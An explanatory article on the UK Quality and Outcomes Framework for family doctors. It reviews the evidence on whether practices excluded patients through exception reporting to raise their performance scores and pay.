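# Exception reporting in the UK Quality and Outcomes Framework: did doctors exclude patients to raise their scores?

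## How the scheme paid doctors and let them exclude patients

The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) is a scheme under which the UK's National Health Service (NHS) pays family doctors for meeting measured standards of care. It began in April 2004 as part of a new national contract, and most of its clinical standards concern long-term illnesses such as heart disease, diabetes, asthma and high blood pressure. Pay for these depends mainly on the percentage of eligible patients who had the recommended test or treatment, or whose results fell within a set limit. Doctors could exclude patients from this calculation, which was called exception reporting. The contract listed the permitted grounds, but doctors decided which of their own patients met them, and they stood to gain from a higher percentage. Researchers have argued since the first year's results about how often doctors excluded patients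 to raise their scores and pay.

### What the contract paid for

People in the UK register with a general practice, which treats everyday illness and refers patients to hospital when they need it. Most of its doctors, called general practitioners (GPs), run the practice as partners rather than working as NHS employees. The NHS scores and pays the practice as a whole, and the partners meet most of the running costs from that income and keep what is left. In the scheme's first two years, the average partnership had about four doctors and 5,200 patients, according to *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008).

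In 2004 the framework had 146 indicators, each measuring one standard, worth a total of 1,050 points. Clinical care accounted for 76 indicators and 550 points. The other points were for areas such as office organisation (for instance, an annual review of patients' complaints), patient surveys and a bonus for ease of access. Some clinical indicators required only that the practice keep a disease register, a list of its patients with a given condition. The argument about exclusions concerns the 65 clinical indicators measured as percentages, which were worth 492 points.

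In England, each point earned an average practice £76 in 2004–5 and about £125 from 2005–6. Gravelle and colleagues, who studied Scottish practices, give £70 for the first year and £124.60 for the second. At the second-year rate, a full score was worth around £130,000 to an average practice. Gravelle and colleagues estimate that the scheme raised GPs' income by about 25%, or £20,000 a year each. They also estimate that it cost the NHS about £1 billion in 2005–6, because practices scored far above the government's forecast.

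### From patients to points

Three counts determine a practice's score on a percentage indicator. N is the number of patients who meet it, P the number on the disease register and E the number the practice has excluded. The figure that sets pay is

reported achievement = N / (P − E)

A practice earned nothing until this figure passed a lower threshold, 25% on all the clinical indicators. From there the points rose in a straight line to an upper threshold, at which the indicator paid its maximum:

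points = maximum points × (reported achievement − lower threshold) / (upper threshold − lower threshold)

Upper thresholds ranged from 50%, for giving beta blockers to heart patients, to 90%, for many of the indicators that rewarded a test or an entry in the notes. Once a practice passed the upper threshold for an indicator, it earned no more by treating or excluding more patients. Economists later used this feature to test for gaming.

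The contract's negotiators set these ceilings below 100% so that GPs would not feel pressured to treat patients whom the treatment might harm. Gravelle and colleagues find that reasoning odd for an indicator that only requires the doctor to record a blood pressure, since taking a reading puts nobody at risk. They also point out that a lower ceiling spreads the same points over a shorter range, so each extra patient within that range earns the practice more points.

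The NHS calculated a practice's payment by multiplying its points by the national price per point, by its list size relative to the average, and by a factor for how common the disease was among its patients. The last factor used a square root, so a practice with twice the usual share of heart patients received roughly 1.4 times as much per point. An excluded patient stayed on the disease register and still counted towards this factor. Removing the patient from the register would have slightly reduced the practice's payment.

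### Whom a practice could leave out

The 2005 rules, which Gravelle and colleagues reproduce, gave nine grounds for exclusion. Five were clinical:

- the review was inappropriate in the patient's particular circumstances, such as terminal illness or extreme frailty;
- the patient was already on the highest dose he or she could tolerate and the reading was still too high;
- the drug was unsuitable, because of an allergy for example;
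- the patient had tried the drug and not tolerated it;
- another illness made the treatment inappropriate, as liver disease might rule out lowering cholesterol.

Under two more grounds, a practice could exclude patients who had failed to attend after at least three invitations in twelve months, and patients who did not agree to the test or treatment, which the rules called informed dissent. The remaining two covered patients who had recently joined the practice or been diagnosed, and patients who needed a hospital or investigative service that was unavailable.

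These grounds differ in how far an outsider could check them. An inspector can check a registration date and count invitations. Whether a patient of 84 is "extremely" frail, or whether a third blood pressure drug would be too many, depends much more on the doctor's opinion. Informed dissent falls somewhere in between, because the refusal has to be in the notes, but the patient's answer may depend on how strongly the doctor recommends the treatment. The contract put no limit on the number of exclusions. *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis*, a study of Scottish practices, describes the outside inspections as incomplete and of unknown effectiveness.

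There were good reasons to allow exclusions. A scheme that paid only on the raw percentage would have rewarded doctors for treating dying patients to a cholesterol target, which they should not do. *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* defends exception reporting as a way to avoid penalising GPs for patient characteristics they cannot control. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework*, a systematic review, argues that practices paid by percentage might prefer healthy, uncomplicated patients who reach the targets easily. If a practice can leave a difficult case out of the count, it has less reason to avoid the patient.

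Before 2004, GPs received fixed sums for screening more than a set percentage of women for cervical cancer, or for vaccinating more than a set percentage of children, and could not exclude anyone. To shrink the denominator, a doctor had to remove patients from the practice's list, leaving them to find another doctor. According to Gravelle and colleagues, GPs knew that this would earn them money, but there were few documented cases, perhaps because the consequences for patients deterred doctors. Exception reporting let a practice shrink the denominator while patients stayed on its list, without their noticing.

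### A worked example

Under one indicator from 2004, practices earned up to 19 points for heart patients with a blood pressure of 150/90 or less. The points increased as the share of heart patients who met this target rose from 25% to 70%. The example that follows uses these thresholds and points, but its other figures are illustrative.

Suppose a practice has 100 heart patients, excludes none of them, and has 60 with controlled blood pressure. It is 35 percentage points into a range of 45, so it earns 35/45 of 19, or 14.8 points. It can reach the full 19 in two ways. One is to bring ten more patients under control. The other is to exclude fifteen of the forty whose blood pressure is still too high, which makes the sum 60/85. (Fourteen would leave it just short, at 69.8%.)

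| | Patients controlled | Patients counted | Reported achievement | Population achievement | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 100 | 60% | 60% | 14.8 |
| Ten more controlled | 70 | 100 | 70% | 70% | 19 |
| Fifteen excluded | 60 | 85 | 70.6% | 60% | 19 |

Population achievement, which Gravelle and colleagues call delivered quality, here means the number of patients who meet the indicator divided by the number who would count if there were no exclusions. Either route, treating more patients or excluding some, brings in about £528 more for a practice of average size and prevalence, at £125 a point. Only treating more patients improves care, though excluding patients produces a slightly higher reported figure.

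Excluding a patient earns a practice less than bringing one more patient's blood pressure under control. At the starting achievement of 60%, an exclusion adds about £32 and a controlled patient adds £53. The ratio of the smaller amount to the larger is close to the practice's reported achievement, so the gap narrows as achievement rises. But an exclusion may take only an entry in the notes, whereas controlling blood pressure that responds poorly to treatment can take several appointments and a change of drugs.

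### Goodhart's law and the meaning of gaming

The worry that using a measure as a target will spoil it is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975), he described how the Bank of England had found a stable relation in past data between the money supply and interest rates, then tried to use it to guide policy. He wrote that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in *Improving Ratings* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about a student.

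*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms by which a measure can fail in this way. In the causal form, the measure and the goal have tended to move together, but someone raises the measure by a step that does nothing for the goal. Dividing 60 by 85 instead of by 100 is such a step, since it changes no patient's blood pressure. In the adversarial form, a second party with its own aims learns what the first is measuring and adapts its behaviour so that the measure serves those aims. Here the NHS wants better care and chose the percentage as a measure of it, while the practice also wants income.

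A practice that reviewed its records and honestly excluded every patient who qualified would raise its reported achievement without treating anyone better, and the new figure might be a fairer account of its work. A rise in exclusions is therefore not by itself evidence of gaming. It also matters why the practice excluded each patient and whether the patient qualified.

Gaming means excluding patients who do not properly qualify, in order to raise reported achievement and pay. A GP who excludes a patient with terminal cancer from the cholesterol indicator does so properly, and would have done so with no money at stake. Money can also prompt proper exclusions. In March, just before the NHS counts the year's results, a practice a few patients short of the upper threshold might check its heart patients with high readings and find that some have been on the highest dose they can tolerate for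 years. Excluding them is proper, even though the doctor looked for them because of the payment. It would be gaming if the doctor then recorded "maximum tolerated dose" for a patient who could well take more.

Gravelle and colleagues build the idea into a model of how a practice behaves. They assume that each practice has a true number of exclusions, which it would report if it applied the criteria properly, and they treat any excess as gaming. Doctors in the model care about patients' health as well as income, and they are deterred from gaming by either unease at breaking professional ethics or the risk of a penalty if someone finds out. Without any such deterrent, the model implies, every practice would reach every upper threshold. Nobody can observe the true number of exclusions. Gravelle and colleagues had only totals for each practice, and a practice that searches its records thoroughly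 for patients who qualify will also have a high total.

### The rules in 2026

NHS England (2019) replaced the term "exception reporting" with "personalised care adjustment", which was intended to reflect patients' circumstances and wishes better. Most of the old grounds for excluding patients survive in NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026), which now groups frailty, drug intolerance and maximum doses under clinical unsuitability. Practices can exclude a patient after two unanswered invitations, except for cervical screening, which still requires three. The guidance forbids blanket exclusions and requires a reason in the notes that an auditor can follow. The scheme ended in Scotland in April 2016, according to *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis*. In England, according to The King's Fund, a health think tank, the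 NHS suspended 32 of the 76 remaining indicators in April 2024 while protecting practices' income from them. NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2025/26* then retired those 32 permanently. Of their 212 points, 71 were removed and 141 moved to indicators for preventing heart disease and stroke. NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2026/27* added 18 points, bringing the total to 582 across 43 indicators. Points still rise in a straight line between the thresholds.

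## What national exclusion rates show

The first national study of exclusions covered the scheme's first year, from April 2004 to March 2005. *Pay-for-Performance Programs in Family Practices in the United Kingdom* (Doran, Fullwood and colleagues, 2006) analysed the results of 8,105 English practices. The government had forecast that practices would earn 75% of the clinical points, but the median practice earned 96.7%. One possible explanation was that practices had excluded many patients.

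The NHS did not publish exclusions for that year, so the researchers inferred them by subtracting the number of patients a practice had counted for an indicator from the number on the disease register. This worked only for indicators that applied to everyone on the register. If an indicator covered only heart patients who smoked, for example, the researchers could not tell from the size of the register how many patients it applied to. The method gave usable figures for 30 of the 76 clinical indicators.

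On those 30, the median exception rate was 6.0%. Rates at individual practices ranged from 0% to 85.8%, and 91 practices (1.1%) excluded more than 15% of their patients. The researchers concluded that a small number of practices seemed to have reached high scores by excluding many patients, but they could not tell whether those practices had sound clinical reasons.

### Why higher scores go with more exclusions

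The 2006 study also compared practices with high and low scores. Of the characteristics examined, the exception rate was the strongest predictor of reported achievement. Each extra percentage point of exclusions was associated with an increase of 0.31 points. Neither this association nor its size shows whether practices were gaming the system, because exclusions raise reported achievement arithmetically whether or not they are proper.

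Suppose a practice has 1,000 patients on a register, of whom 829 meet the target, and it has excluded 60 of the others. Its reported achievement is 829/940, or 88.2%. Excluding ten more patients who miss the target raises this to 829/930, or 89.1%, a gain of about 0.95 points. The gain is the same whether all ten are dying or the doctor picked them for the money. If the practice instead chose the ten at random from the patients it still counts, about nine of them would meet the target, and on average its reported achievement would not change.

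Proper exclusions are much closer to the first case than to the random draw, because patients who cannot tolerate a drug, or who never come in for a review, mostly miss the target. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2012) report in *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* that by 2008–9 the NHS's software counted any patient who met an indicator as a success, even if the practice had earlier excluded that patient. Only patients who missed the target could then appear in the figures as exclusions.

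When practices have identical patients and give identical care, either searching the records carefully or gaming the system leads to more exclusions and a higher score.

Differences between patients can weaken the link between exception rates and reported achievement. If two practices treat their suitable patients equally well, but one has more terminally ill patients and properly excludes them all, that practice will have a higher exception rate but the same reported achievement. Across such practices there would be no link. The observed 0.31 could come from many mixtures of these cases, with or without gaming. It also can't safely be compared closely with 0.95, because the regression may cover a wider set of indicators than the 30 for which the researchers could infer exclusions. *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* reports that Scottish practices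 with more points also had more exclusions in 2010–13, but this finding is ambiguous in the same way.

### Rates after the first year

The NHS had actual counts of exclusions from the framework's second year. *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (Doran, Fullwood and colleagues, 2008) used them to examine 65 indicators in 2005–6. The median exception rate was 5.3%, and the middle half of practices had rates between 4.0% and 6.9%.

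The rate then stayed at around 5%. In England it was 5.26% in 2007–8 and 4.87% in 2008–9, according to NHS Digital's official *Quality and Outcomes Framework* statistics. Martin Roland's *Should doctors be able to exclude patients from pay-for-performance schemes?* (2016) gives a rate of 5.5% for 2014–15. Roland is not a detached observer, since he advised on the negotiations that produced the scheme and helped to develop exception reporting.

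The overall rate is the share of opportunities for care, rather than of patients, that ended in an exclusion. A patient with diabetes counts once for each diabetes indicator, and again for the heart indicators if they also have heart disease. A single decision that a frail patient should have no diabetes review can therefore add a dozen or more exclusions to the total.

Rates also differed greatly between indicators. In the 2008 study, doctors were most likely to exclude patients from indicators that required a treatment or a result such as controlled blood pressure, and least likely to exclude them from routine checks and offers of treatment. In 2008–9 the official rate was 6.88% for outcome indicators and 1.70% for process indicators. Doran and colleagues (2012) found a median rate of 0% on seven indicators and 24.4% on the one for giving beta blockers to heart patients.

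One would expect honest doctors to exclude more patients from treatment and outcome targets than from measurement targets, as happened here, because almost anyone can have a blood pressure reading but the drugs that lower it do not suit everyone. One would also expect this pattern from gaming, because treatment and outcome targets are harder to reach and often pay more. Under the 2004 contract, practices earned up to 20 points for recording the blood pressure of patients with hypertension and up to 56 for controlling it.

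The 2008 study also found that the characteristics of patients and practices explained only 2.7% of the variance in exclusion rates between practices. This offers some reassurance that practices were not excluding poor or elderly patients wholesale. Doctors' judgement, the quality of record-keeping, chance variation in small registers and gaming could all have contributed to the remaining variance.

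The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of widespread gaming. *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2008) quotes their stronger statement that fears of high cost and wide abuse "appear to be unfounded".

### The reasons practices recorded

Practices had to enter a reason for each exclusion they made, but the NHS did not publish the reasons. Doran and colleagues (2012) obtained the reasons recorded in 2008–9 for 8,229 English practices, over 99.9% of the total. They could analyse 37 of the 62 clinical indicators that then allowed exclusions. The median exception rate was 2.7% on those 37, compared with 4.5% on all 62.

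Logistical reasons accounted for 40.6% of the exclusions. Nearly all of these were patients who had recently joined the practice or been diagnosed. The practice's software excluded them automatically, so doctors had little opportunity to game these exclusions. Informed dissent accounted for another 30.1%.

Roland attributed 26.3% of exclusions to clinical reasons. In 7.6% of exclusions, the patient could not take a drug or a higher dose of it, and in 18.7% the practice judged the patient unsuitable. (The 2012 paper's abstract gives 18.7% for contraindications, but its main text gives 7.6%.) The "unsuitable" group includes both very frail patients and those who had not responded to three invitations, although non-response is far easier to check than frailty.

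For the other 25 indicators, including every treatment indicator, the NHS's system did not distinguish a patient's refusal from a clinical contraindication. The reasons would be most useful for the treatment indicators, which had the highest exception rates, with a median of 10.0%. The median rate of informed dissent on the 25 indicators was between 0.73% and 4.8%, depending on how one divides the unclear cases.

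The system also stored only one reason per patient for each indicator. If two applied, it kept whichever came first in a fixed order, so the data undercount reasons late in that order.

More fundamentally, the national data cannot show whether a recorded reason was true, because the practice supplied it and a false entry produces the same code as a true one. For informed dissent, the practice had to contact the patient personally and write the patient's reasons in the notes, but the national data contained only the code. Most practices rarely used this code, and the median rate on the 37 indicators was 0.44%. One practice in ten exceeded 2.2%, and one in a hundred exceeded 5.7%. Doran and colleagues take the low median to mean that patients broadly accepted the care the scheme paid for. They add that practices had little need to record a refusal once they had passed the upper threshold, so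 some refusals probably went unrecorded.

### How much exclusions were worth

The 2008 study estimated that exclusions cost about 1.5% of the cost of the whole scheme. Doran and colleagues (2012) estimated the cost for 2008–9 by comparing each practice's actual payment on each indicator with what it would have received if it had excluded nobody and treated the same patients. The difference was £30.8 million across England, or £3,834 for the average practice. It amounted to 5.4% of the clinical points that practices scored, a figure that is not directly comparable with the 2008 study's share of the whole scheme's cost.

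The £30.8 million includes the money from every proper exclusion, so it is best read as an upper limit on what practices gained from gaming that year. Averaged across practices, it comes to less than £1,000 per doctor in a four-doctor partnership. Some practices will have gained far more, and the estimate doesn't include any harm to patients who went without treatment.

Two indicators accounted for £8.4 million of the total. One was for assessing the severity of depression in newly diagnosed patients (£4.5 million), and the other was for reviewing the care of people with psychotic illness. Doctors often excluded patients from the depression indicator for logistical reasons. Many found the indicator unworkable, and in 2011 an official advisory committee recommended dropping it. Much of the £4.5 million probably reflects a badly designed target.

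The total was low mainly because most practices had passed the upper threshold on most indicators before they excluded anyone, so exclusions on those indicators earned them nothing. On the 37 indicators with known reasons, practices in the most deprived quarter of areas had a median exception rate of 2.9%, only slightly higher than the 2.6% in the most affluent quarter. But across all the clinical indicators, practices in the most deprived quarter gained more from exclusions, £4,093 each compared with £3,586, because their achievement was lower and more of them were still below the threshold.

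Because the upper thresholds were below 100%, a practice could also leave some patients untreated without excluding them and still receive full pay. Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues (2008), in *"Mind the gap!" Evaluation of the performance gap attributable to exception reporting*, measured the effects of exclusions and thresholds in 8,407 English practices in 2005–6. They took the percentage of the maximum payment that practices received for each indicator and subtracted the percentage of all eligible patients who got the care. The gap averaged 13.3 percentage points over 65 indicators. They attributed a part equal to the exception rate, 48% of the gap, to exclusions and the remaining 52% to thresholds.

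| Indicator | Gap between pay and care (points) | From exclusions | From thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta blockers in heart disease | 48.0 | 25.2 | 22.8 |
| Blood sugar control in diabetes | 43.4 | 12.7 | 30.7 |
| Cholesterol control after stroke | 34.8 | 14.7 | 20.1 |
| Flu vaccination in asthma | 33.6 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| Blood pressure control in diabetes | 30.4 | 8.0 | 22.4 |
| Blood pressure control in hypertension | 25.7 | 5.5 | 20.2 |
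| Recording blood pressure in diabetes | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

For blood pressure, the thresholds explained much more of the gap than exclusions did. A practice could receive the full payment for hypertension even if three in ten of its counted patients were above the limit, and did not have to give a reason for any of them.

Fleetcroft and colleagues argue that all maximum thresholds should be 100%, because exception reporting already allows for patients the treatment does not suit. Their argument depends on doctors excluding patients honestly, since with a threshold of 100% a practice would gain from excluding any patient who missed the target. The lower thresholds left some patients untreated, but they also meant that most practices had no financial reason to game most indicators.

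### Whether low rates rule out gaming

The median practice excluded 5.3% of its opportunities for care, and some of those exclusions were automatic, so most practices cannot have been improperly removing large numbers of patients across the whole scheme. Some later authors have gone further and treated the low national rates as settling the question of gaming. *Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach*, for example, describes exclusions as a tiny minority of cases and concerns about gaming as unsubstantiated.

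National exclusion rates are much less useful for detecting gaming on a small scale, which may be all a practice needs. Suppose a practice has 100 heart patients, 68 of whom have controlled blood pressure, and the upper threshold is 70%. Excluding three of the other 32 raises its score to 68/97, or 70.1%, and earns it the full payment, a gain of about £106 at £125 a point. If the practice did the same on five of 65 indicators, each with 100 patients, its overall exception rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice in the practice's own total or in a national average.

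There is also no standard for judging whether 5% is low, because the true share of patients who qualified for exclusion is unknown. If it was 8%, practices were excluding too few patients, and if it was 3%, many of their exclusions were improper. High rates at individual practices are also hard to judge. Fleetcroft and colleagues report that 5.4% of practices had an average exception rate above 10% in 2005–6, but a practice that looks after several nursing homes might legitimately reach that figure. Roland finds some evidence of gaming, but not on a large scale, and wants closer outside scrutiny of practices whose rates stay high.

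*Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* reports that practices that left the scheme tended to have lower exception rates than those that stayed. Practices that left had much less reason to game the scheme, but also much less reason to record proper exclusions. The researchers could not judge from the data whether the exclusions were clinically justified or reflected patients' choices.

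Doran and colleagues (2012) report the national result that looks most like gaming. Practices that had missed the maximum payment on an indicator in 2007–8 had exception rates on it about 2.3 percentage points higher in 2008–9 than practices that had earned the maximum. Missing the maximum had more influence on exception rates than any other factor in their analysis. Rates were also higher on indicators worth more points. The researchers accept that gaming could explain some of these patterns and call for more direct investigation.

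Innocent explanations are also possible. A practice with many patients who cannot reach a target will tend to miss the maximum and exclude more patients than other practices every year. Another practice, disappointed by its score, might check its records properly for the first time and find patients who qualify for exclusion. To distinguish these explanations from gaming, researchers need to compare practices or years with similar patients but different financial gains from excluding them.

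## Whether practices excluded more patients when it paid them to

Hugh Gravelle, Matt Sutton and Ada Ma made such a comparison using the results of Scottish practices in the scheme's first two years. The comparison relies on the upper threshold, because an extra exclusion earned money for a practice below it and nothing for a practice above it. They looked specifically at the indicators on which practices stood to gain. Gravelle was also an author of the 2008 English study that found little evidence of widespread gaming.

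### The threshold test

The test comes from their model, in which doctors value patients' health as well as income and gaming carries a cost:

practice's satisfaction = b × N + payment − cost of treatment − cost of gaming

N is again the number of patients who meet the indicator, and b is the value the doctors place on treating one more of them, apart from any payment. The downside of gaming grows with each improper exclusion, and by more each time.

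If a practice has P patients on the register, excludes E of them and meets the target for N, one more exclusion raises its reported achievement by about N / (P − E)². Below the upper threshold, higher achievement earns the practice more money, so it keeps adding improper exclusions until the drawbacks of another would outweigh the extra money. For some practices, even the first improper exclusion isn't worth the money, so they make none. Above the threshold, practices have no reason to game. Of two otherwise similar practices, the one below the threshold can therefore be expected to exclude more patients.

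Comparing practices above and below the threshold in the same year is an unreliable test, because exclusions themselves move practices across it. Suppose a practice has 100 heart patients, 65 of them with controlled blood pressure, and needs 70% for full pay. If it improperly excludes eight of the 35 patients without controlled blood pressure, its reported achievement becomes 65/92, or 70.7%. The comparison would wrongly count it among the practices with no financial reason to exclude patients. In the Scottish data, practices above the threshold in 2005–6 did have higher exception rates that year, by about 10%.

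Gravelle and colleagues sorted practices by whether they were below or above the threshold on each indicator in 2004–5. Practices learned from the first year's results where they had fallen short, and the price per point then rose by about three-quarters. That increased the reward for excluding patients on indicators below the threshold, while the reward stayed at zero on indicators already above it. If practices were gaming the scheme, they should have excluded more patients in 2005–6 on the indicators where they had been below the threshold the year before.

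The data covered 916 practices and 65 indicators, giving 56,980 practice–indicator pairs. In 14,384 of these pairs, about a quarter, the practice had been below the upper threshold in 2004–5. The analysis adjusted for the age, health, deprivation and ethnicity of the local population, for practice features such as size, and for the usual exception rate on each indicator. It compared rates within 2005–6 and did not track how each practice's rate had changed since the first year.

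### How large the difference was

In the pairs that had been below the threshold, the average exception rate was 8.55%. The regression coefficient for having been above it was −0.165. The regression was of a kind used for counts (negative binomial), in which a coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the rate, so the rate without the incentive would have been

8.55% × e^(−0.165) = 7.25%

This second figure is an estimate for the same pairs, not the rate at other practices. The difference is 1.3 percentage points, or about 15% of the exclusions in those pairs. Averaged over all 56,980 pairs, it is a third of a percentage point, which would be hard to notice in a national rate. Gravelle's two findings are therefore compatible. An ordinary linear regression on the same data gave a smaller difference of 0.73 points.

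The working paper's abstract gives another estimate, that practices may have improperly excluded 0.87% of patients in these pairs, or 10.9% of all those excluded. The same two figures appear in the abstract of Gravelle and colleagues' 2007 version, so they were probably left over from it. The *Economic Journal* published the study in 2010. In Development Impact's *Sifting through data to detect deliberate misreporting in pay-for-performance schemes*, World Bank economist Jed Friedman gives the published rates as 8.6% and 7.2% and calls the gaming relatively slight.

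When the researchers analysed each indicator separately, 60 of the 65 had lower exception rates where practices had previously been above the threshold, and the difference was statistically significant for 36. The size of the effect varied widely. Gaming would produce a negative number in the last column of the table.

| Indicator | Practices below the threshold, 2004–5 | Exception rate, 2005–6 | Difference in exception rate if previously above the threshold |
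|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking advice in hypertension | 16.4% | 0.7% | −57% |
| Asthma diagnosis confirmed | 19.8% | 6.4% | −42% |
| Blood pressure control in diabetes | 4.5% | 7.6% | −37% |
| Blood pressure control in hypertension | 33.6% | 5.7% | −23% |
| Cholesterol control in heart disease | 19.5% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Beta blockers in heart disease | 3.9% | 27.6% | +5% (not significant) |
| Flu vaccination in asthma | 48.9% | 26.6% | +8% |
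| Epilepsy patients free of seizures | 63.5% | 21.6% | +11% |

The three indicators with the highest exception rates were those for beta blockers, flu vaccination in asthma and freedom from seizures, and all three are among the five that showed the opposite pattern. A high exception rate was evidently a poor guide to where money had influenced exclusions. Many asthma patients, for example, may decline a flu vaccination regardless of what the practice would earn.

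### Other explanations for the difference

A practice that has just missed its target also has a reason to search its records for patients who properly qualify for exclusion, and in the Scottish data these exclusions would be indistinguishable from gaming. If practices safely above the threshold did not search, 7.25% would understate the share of patients who qualified, and 8.55% might be closer. The test is good evidence that exclusions responded to money, but it cannot show that any particular exclusion was improper.

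Practices below the threshold may instead have had more patients in both years who could not reach the targets. Gravelle and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely to explain their result, because they adjusted for many characteristics. They also compared indicators within each practice, to see whether it excluded more patients on those where it had fallen short. This method, known as practice fixed effects, removes any difference that affects all of a practice's indicators alike.

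The effect fell by half, to a coefficient of −0.081. By the same arithmetic as before, that is an excess of about 0.7 percentage points, or 8% of the exclusions in those pairs. Gaming may still explain some of the other half, because the method also removes the effect of a practice's general willingness to game. The method does not account for differences confined to one disease, such as an unusual number of frail patients with diabetes.

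Their remaining argument uses the comparison by current position. If hard-to-treat patients explained the result, practices below the threshold in 2005–6 should also have had high exception rates that year, but their rates were lower. This argument seems less persuasive because exclusions push a practice above the threshold in the same year, as in the example of the 100 heart patients, and that effect could hide a lasting difference between practices' patients.

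Some of the extra exclusions at practices that had been below the threshold may also have come from the counting rules. Patients recorded as unsuitable who met the target anyway were counted as successes, not exclusions. If two practices each recorded ten frail patients as unsuitable, and four met the target at one practice but none did at the other, the first would show six exclusions and the second ten. Practices that had been below the threshold probably had more patients missing the target the next year too, so they could show more exclusions even if they applied the criteria in the same way as other practices.

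The estimate could also be too low, because some practices may have reached the threshold in 2004–5 by gaming and would have needed to do so again to stay there. The test puts them in the group with no incentive, which raises that group's exception rate and shrinks the difference. It is hard to say which of these errors is larger.

### Practice traits, disease registers and unpaid treatment

Gravelle and colleagues had a second test for gaming. The number of justified exclusions should depend on the patients and not on the practice, so if two practices have similar patients but different exception rates, one of them may be gaming. Rates were about 8% higher at former "fundholders", practices that had volunteered in the 1990s to hold a budget for their patients' drugs and planned hospital care. The researchers took volunteering as a sign that a practice was alert to financial incentives. Rates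 were also higher where fewer practices competed for the same patients.

Friedman, in the Development Impact post, considers the assumption behind this test rather strong, and one of the study's results supports him. Practices in a voluntary network that gave regular feedback on quality of care had exception rates about 6% higher than other practices. The researchers expected the network's practices to have unusually complete records, and a practice with such records will find more patients who properly qualify for exclusion. Former fundholders may also have kept better records.

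Practices could also change the denominator by changing who was on the disease register. Below the upper threshold, a shorter register raised the percentage, which earned a practice more than it lost through the payment adjustment for how common the disease was. Above the threshold, only that adjustment mattered, so a longer register earned more. For eight diseases, the researchers compared each register with the number of patients expected from the ages and sexes on the practice's list. Practices above the threshold on all of a disease's indicators in 2004–5 had registers about 3.5% larger the next year than practices above it on none.

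This evidence is weaker than the result for exclusions, because when the researchers compared each practice only with itself, the difference fell to 1.6% and was no longer significant. They point out that a practice above the threshold for one disease was usually above it for others, which left little to compare. In the abstract of the 2010 article, Gravelle and colleagues report differences in disease rates only between practices, but differences in exception rates both between and within them. A longer register may also benefit patients, for example if a practice tests more people for diabetes because it is paid for each new case, and the cases are real.

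The same study found evidence that doctors were not simply maximising their income. Practices above the upper threshold in 2005–6 could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing any pay. Gravelle and colleagues see this as a sign that GPs cared about patients as well as money. Caution probably contributed, since a practice aiming at exactly 70% could lose money if a few blood pressure readings were above target in March. Doctors would also have given some of the treatment as routine care without the scheme. Still, a practice interested only in income would have had little reason to exceed the threshold by so much.

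### Exclusions towards the end of the year

Richardson (2013), in *Quality-based payment in health care*, a Harvard doctoral thesis, used electronic records to track monthly exclusions of patients with heart disease and patients with diabetes. Like the Scottish researchers, he examined whether a practice excluded fewer patients once it was above the upper thresholds, but he used its position in the previous month and compared each practice with itself at other times. He found no effect for heart disease and a small one for diabetes. When the share of diabetes points on which a practice had reached the maximum rose by 21 percentage points, its exclusions fell by 5.8%.

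The time of year mattered much more. Practices excluded 0.57% of their diabetes patients in an average month, but in March, the last month before the NHS counted the results, the rate was 1.3 percentage points higher than in April. For heart disease, the difference was about 0.6 points.

Proper exclusions would also bunch at the end of the year, since the three invitations take time and a good doctor will keep trying before giving up. It is more telling that, for diabetes, the peak was larger in practices below the upper thresholds. The March rate was 2.7 points higher than April's for a practice below the threshold on every diabetes indicator, but only 0.6 points higher for a practice above it on every one. Practices below the thresholds would have had more untreated patients left in March, which could account for part of the gap, but the gap is also what one would expect if practices checked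 their scores and excluded patients where they were short. For heart disease, the corresponding difference was not statistically significant.

Richardson also calculates that practices often lost money by excluding patients, and concludes that they were not very sophisticated about it. But he assumes that an exclusion lowers the payment factor for disease prevalence. If that factor depends only on the disease register, as Gravelle and colleagues describe it, an exclusion above the threshold cost the practice nothing. Even then, many practices would have recorded exclusions that earned them nothing, which is hard to explain as gaming.

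### When the incentive changed

Comparisons between practices are always uncertain because their patients may differ. A change in the payment rules is a better test, because the patients stay much the same while the reward for excluding them changes. In April 2006 the NHS raised the upper thresholds on nine clinical indicators and left many others unchanged. In *The Tougher the Better*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2012) found that reported achievement in Scotland then improved on the indicators with higher thresholds, relative to the others. However, they did not measure exclusions, and they say their analysis does not account for gaming. Since exclusions raise reported achievement, they could explain some of the improvement.

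An English study by Kontopantelis and others did measure exclusions for the indicator that rewarded flu vaccination of heart patients. Feng and colleagues report that it found a 5% increase in the upper threshold was associated with a 0.26% increase in the proportion of heart patients excluded. The increase is very small, but it is in the same direction as the Scottish result and is harder to attribute to differences between practices' patients. The result covers only one indicator, and a higher threshold gives practices more reason to record proper exclusions as well as improper ones.

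In 2017–18, local health managers in Tower Hamlets, east London, let practices swap the framework's payments for a local incentive scheme without losing income, and 29 of 36 did so. According to *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, exception rates at these practices fell on ten of sixteen indicators, significantly on four. At the seven practices that stayed in the framework, rates rose on thirteen of the sixteen, though none significantly.

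For blood sugar control in diabetes, the exception rate fell from 8% to 5% at the practices that left and rose from 5% to 7% at those that stayed. Better blood sugar control does not explain the fall at the practices that left, because the share of all their diabetes patients who met the target also fell, from 61% to 58%. The local scheme still rewarded this indicator, so the incentive had changed but not disappeared.

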